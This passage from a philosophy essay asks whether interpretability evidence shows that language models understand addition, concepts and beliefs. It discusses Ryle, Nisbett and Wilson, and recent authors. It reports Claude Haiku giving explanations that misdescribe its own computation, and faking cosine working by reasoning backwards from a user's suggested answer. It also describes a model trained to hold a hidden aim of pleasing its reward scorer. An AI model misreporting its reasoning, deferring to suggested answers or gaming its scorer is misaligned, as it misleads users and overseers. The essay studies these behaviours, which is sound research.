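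We can therefore be fairly confident that the two pathways help to produce 95, but less confident that nothing else does. The study also doesn't show how newer models add.

### "Carried the 1"

The researchers also traced the conversation in which they asked for an explanation, and found the same features behind the answer. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, and it learned to do sums as training adjusted the network until it gave the right answers.

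The model may understand addition even though the working it gave had nothing to do with how it got the answer. If a student copied 95 from her neighbour and made up some working, we would doubt that she understood addition because we would expect her to fail with nobody to copy from. That reason doesn't apply to the model, which can do the next sum without help.

The working is also correct. Someone who asks "How did you get that?" may want to know the steps that led to the answer or what justifies it. If a student simply sees that 36 and 59 make 95, she can still justify her answer by carrying the 1. The teacher in Ryle's long-division example would be only half reassured, since the model could justify its answer but not describe the steps it took.

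Another defence of the model is that people also misreport how they think. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that we often can't observe the processes behind our own judgements, and give whatever explanation seems plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. Almost all of them denied that its position had influenced them. A chess player may be wrong about why she moved her bishop and still understand chess very well.

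This comparison is less helpful with arithmetic. A person who adds 60 to 36 and takes away 1 can usually tell us that she did, and we would find it strange if she always said she had carried the one. The model seems to lack this ability to report how it added. On the neutral reading, this counts against saying that it knows how it adds, but not against saying that it can add. Insisting that it must have followed the rule it recites would repeat what Ryle called the intellectualist legend.

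Unlike "It can add", "It carried the 1" reports something that happened on a particular occasion. Ryle accepted that people do sums silently in their heads, so a neutral reader can accept that there are facts about how someone did a sum. Evidence from inside the network can show that a claim like "It carried the 1" is false.

### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz take up Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections". They distinguish three kinds of connection and look for an inner structure behind each.

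*Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of a thing to a single feature. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and responded more strongly to it than to other bridges. When they amplified the feature, the model kept returning to the bridge whatever the subject. For example, it named the Golden Gate Bridge when asked which food at McDonald's has the most calories.

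*State-of-the-world understanding* connects features into facts, and may keep those facts up to date. One example is a network that learned to play legal moves in Othello. Later researchers found that a simple probe could identify the state of each square if it classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of "black", "white" or "empty". When they altered the network's record of a square, the network chose moves that fitted the altered board.

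*Principled understanding* connects many facts to a rule that covers them all. Researchers trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. On this clock 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. At first the network memorised the sums it had seen and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through its training examples, it began to get nearly all the new ones right as well. The researchers worked out how:

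1. The network represents 55 as 55/113 of a full turn around a circle, and 71 as 71/113 of a turn.
2. Together these make 126/113 of a turn, which ends at the same point as 13/113.
3. On one circle, the answers 12 and 14 score almost as well as 13. The network therefore repeats the calculation at five different speeds of rotation and combines the scores, and only 13 does well on all of them.

Beckmann and Queloz don't quite settle whether these structures make up understanding or are evidence of it. They call the structures "indicators" in their title, and they say that principled understanding shows in correct answers to new cases. A neutral reader can accept this. But they also say that such understanding involves replacing a store of examples with a compact rule, which is a fact about what happens inside the system, and that the structures may "constitute" forms of understanding.

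The choice matters when we compare the small network with Haiku. If we go by inner structure, the small network seems to understand its kind of addition better, because it learned one principle, while Haiku combines several rough methods. Beckmann and Queloz say such *parallel mechanisms* are normal in language models. If we go by what each can do, Haiku is far more capable, because it can add without being told to, while the small network can answer only one kind of question.

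Lindsey and colleagues found, for example, that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active when the model processes certain academic citations. One is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 should have appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, the year the model predicts. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998. The original feature is also active in a table of astronomical measurements. The model predicts that an observation that began at minute 6 will end at minute 45, because the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes.

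Beckmann and Queloz allow that a model may understand some things without finding a simple principle. They suggest that people look for simple principles partly because they can't keep a thousand rules of thumb in mind, whereas a model can. This is easier to accept if the model's inner structures are evidence of understanding. If a thousand rough methods can support understanding as well as one principle, it is presumably because they let the model do as much.

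### Whether researchers can find a mind by looking inside

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) believe that ChatGPT understands questions and has beliefs and desires, and that we can learn this by talking to it. Suppose four people run a race and exactly two of them tie. There are six ways to choose the pair that ties and six ways to order the pair and the other two runners, which gives 36 possible results. Cappelen and Dever think that if a model answers "36", we should assume it reasoned its way there unless we have evidence that it didn't. They deny that we need to find the steps inside it. Being able to detect an inner representation is, in their words, "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the presence of a mental state.

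Cappelen and Dever argue that a speaker can follow grammatical rules without using them as she talks. They imagine a speaker whose brain contains a complete set of these rules but who talks by means of quick shortcuts, which her brain checks against the rules now and then and corrects. Someone who examined her brain while she was talking would find only the shortcuts. Cappelen and Dever think she is still following the rules, because the rules have shaped the shortcuts and are the standard for whether her sentences are correct. They add that the rules could do this from outside her head, for instance if a linguist corrected her when necessary.

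Haiku's pathways look like shortcuts of this kind, since its training presumably corrected them against sums that people had done properly. This supports saying that the model is adding rather than making lucky estimates, but it doesn't support the model's explanation that it carried the 1. Similarly, a child who memorizes that 36 and 59 make 95 hasn't carried the 1 herself, even if her teacher worked out the sum that way.

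Cappelen and Dever argue that detecting a representation isn't sufficient, using networks that recognise animals in photographs as an example. Researchers may find the image that most strongly activates part of a network, see that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the part detects snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels that the researchers call a snout. Similarly, if neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, this wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

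This is a good objection to naming a feature after what it looks like, but Lindsey and colleagues also test what their features do. Haiku correctly says that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. The researchers found features that seemed to represent Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. When they suppressed these and activated California features identified from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If the neurons in the shape of Argentina had nothing to do with the country, rearranging them into the shape of Chile wouldn't make you talk about Santiago.

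Cappelen and Dever could reply that a feature can have these effects without being about Texas. But they accept that such results, combined with further philosophical argument, might support conclusions about what a model represents. Although they write in a heading that interpretability "can't help" us discover mental states, they argue only that it can't do so by itself.

### What the labels depend on

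The researchers sometimes mislabelled features even in arithmetic. They first thought the 6-and-9 feature represented any sum ending in 5, based on the passages in which it was active. Researchers can check a feature for addition against all 10,000 combinations from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, but they can't test every situation in which a model might believe or want something.

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that we can't identify a mental state from a model's internals without observing what the model does in many different settings. Suppose a probe detects a pattern that is usually present when a model reads a true sentence. The pattern might track truth, or it might track what experts widely believe, if the two coincide in the test sentences. One early probe did well on affirmative sentences but failed on negated ones.

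A better probe might still fail to distinguish belief from *acceptance*, which is treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. An engineer may assume, for safety, that a beam is weaker than she thinks it is. If we asked her to bet on its strength, she would go by what she believes. Belief depends on evidence and changes much less than acceptance does when the stakes change. To tell them apart, we have to vary the stakes and see what she does. The sixteen questions about each kidney patient were a limited test of this sort, because the stakes changed while the patient stayed the same.

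Intentions raise a similar problem. When Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". We might say it intended to end the line that way. But a philosopher whom Friedman and Duede discuss doubts that features like these amount to human intentions, partly because the word the model doesn't choose can keep influencing the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a Plan B in mind and carry out Plan A in ways that leave Plan B open. The activity of these features fits both descriptions. It would help to know what the model does if we rule out "rabbit" halfway through the line.

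Friedman and Duede borrow their argument from a dispute in neuroscience. We have to see birds fly before we can ask what feathers contribute, and nobody would discover flight by examining an ostrich feather. Similarly, researchers studying weakly electric fish had stimulated them with broad electrical signals. They realised only when they watched the fish hunt that broad signals mostly come from other fish, and that prey produce narrow ones. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

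Unlike Cappelen and Dever, Friedman and Duede expect that looking inside models may contribute a good deal to this sort of research. Their argument shows that we need behaviour to interpret what we find inside, but we could still learn more from the inside after seeing some of the behaviour.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote out its working as if it had calculated the cosine, gave it as 0.8, and multiplied by 5 to get 4. The diagram showed that it had started from the suggested answer and divided by 5 to get 0.8.

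This explanation implies that a different suggestion would produce a different answer. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the model's answer changed to match. When the problem instead required the square root of 64, the model found 8 and reached the right answer whatever they suggested.

From the written working alone, a neutral reader couldn't tell whether the model had calculated the cosine or worked backwards from a suggested answer. The evidence from inside the model gave her reason to expect it to agree with other people's answers to problems it couldn't solve. This is a disposition, and researchers can test for it by changing the suggested answer. Pfungst found the right test for Clever Hans without looking inside the horse, but looking inside a language model can help researchers decide which test to try.

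We could also test the model's claim to carry by looking at its mistakes on harder sums. A person who adds 36 and 59 and forgets to carry gets 85, which is ten too low. A system that combines a last digit from one pathway with a rough estimate from another could be ten too low or ten too high, depending on which way the estimate is wrong. Mistakes of both kinds would be evidence against the model's claim, and we could gather that evidence without examining the model's internals again.

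Evidence from inside a model can also help separate two explanations of the same behavior. Researchers trained another model in a way that gave it a hidden aim of pleasing the system that scored its answers. Its training texts described that system's odd preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes and for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model wrote such verses without being trained directly to do so. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features connected with the scoring system's preferences, the probability of an extra verse fell from about 48% to about 12%. When the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, its answer depended more on a separate habit of mentioning chocolate whenever food came up, although suppressing the same features did change the answer to "vegetables".

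Both responses would please the scoring system, but if the model learned that the system now disliked both verses and chocolate, it would probably drop the verses more readily. We can therefore use "It wants to please the scorer" to predict what the model will do with poems better than what it will do with soup. Similar evidence could also help settle which of her two reasons led Alice to go to the office.

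A neutral reader may say that Block's robot doesn't understand, because each of its successes has a separate explanation. Inner evidence also shows that this reason doesn't apply to Haiku's addition. The model's feature for adding a 6 and a 9 contributes both to ordinary sums and to the year of a citation, and when the researchers replaced it, the year changed as the arithmetic predicts.

But she doesn't have to say "Haiku can add" means it has these two pathways. If a later model turns out to carry the 1, a tutor who says both models can add is saying the same thing about each.
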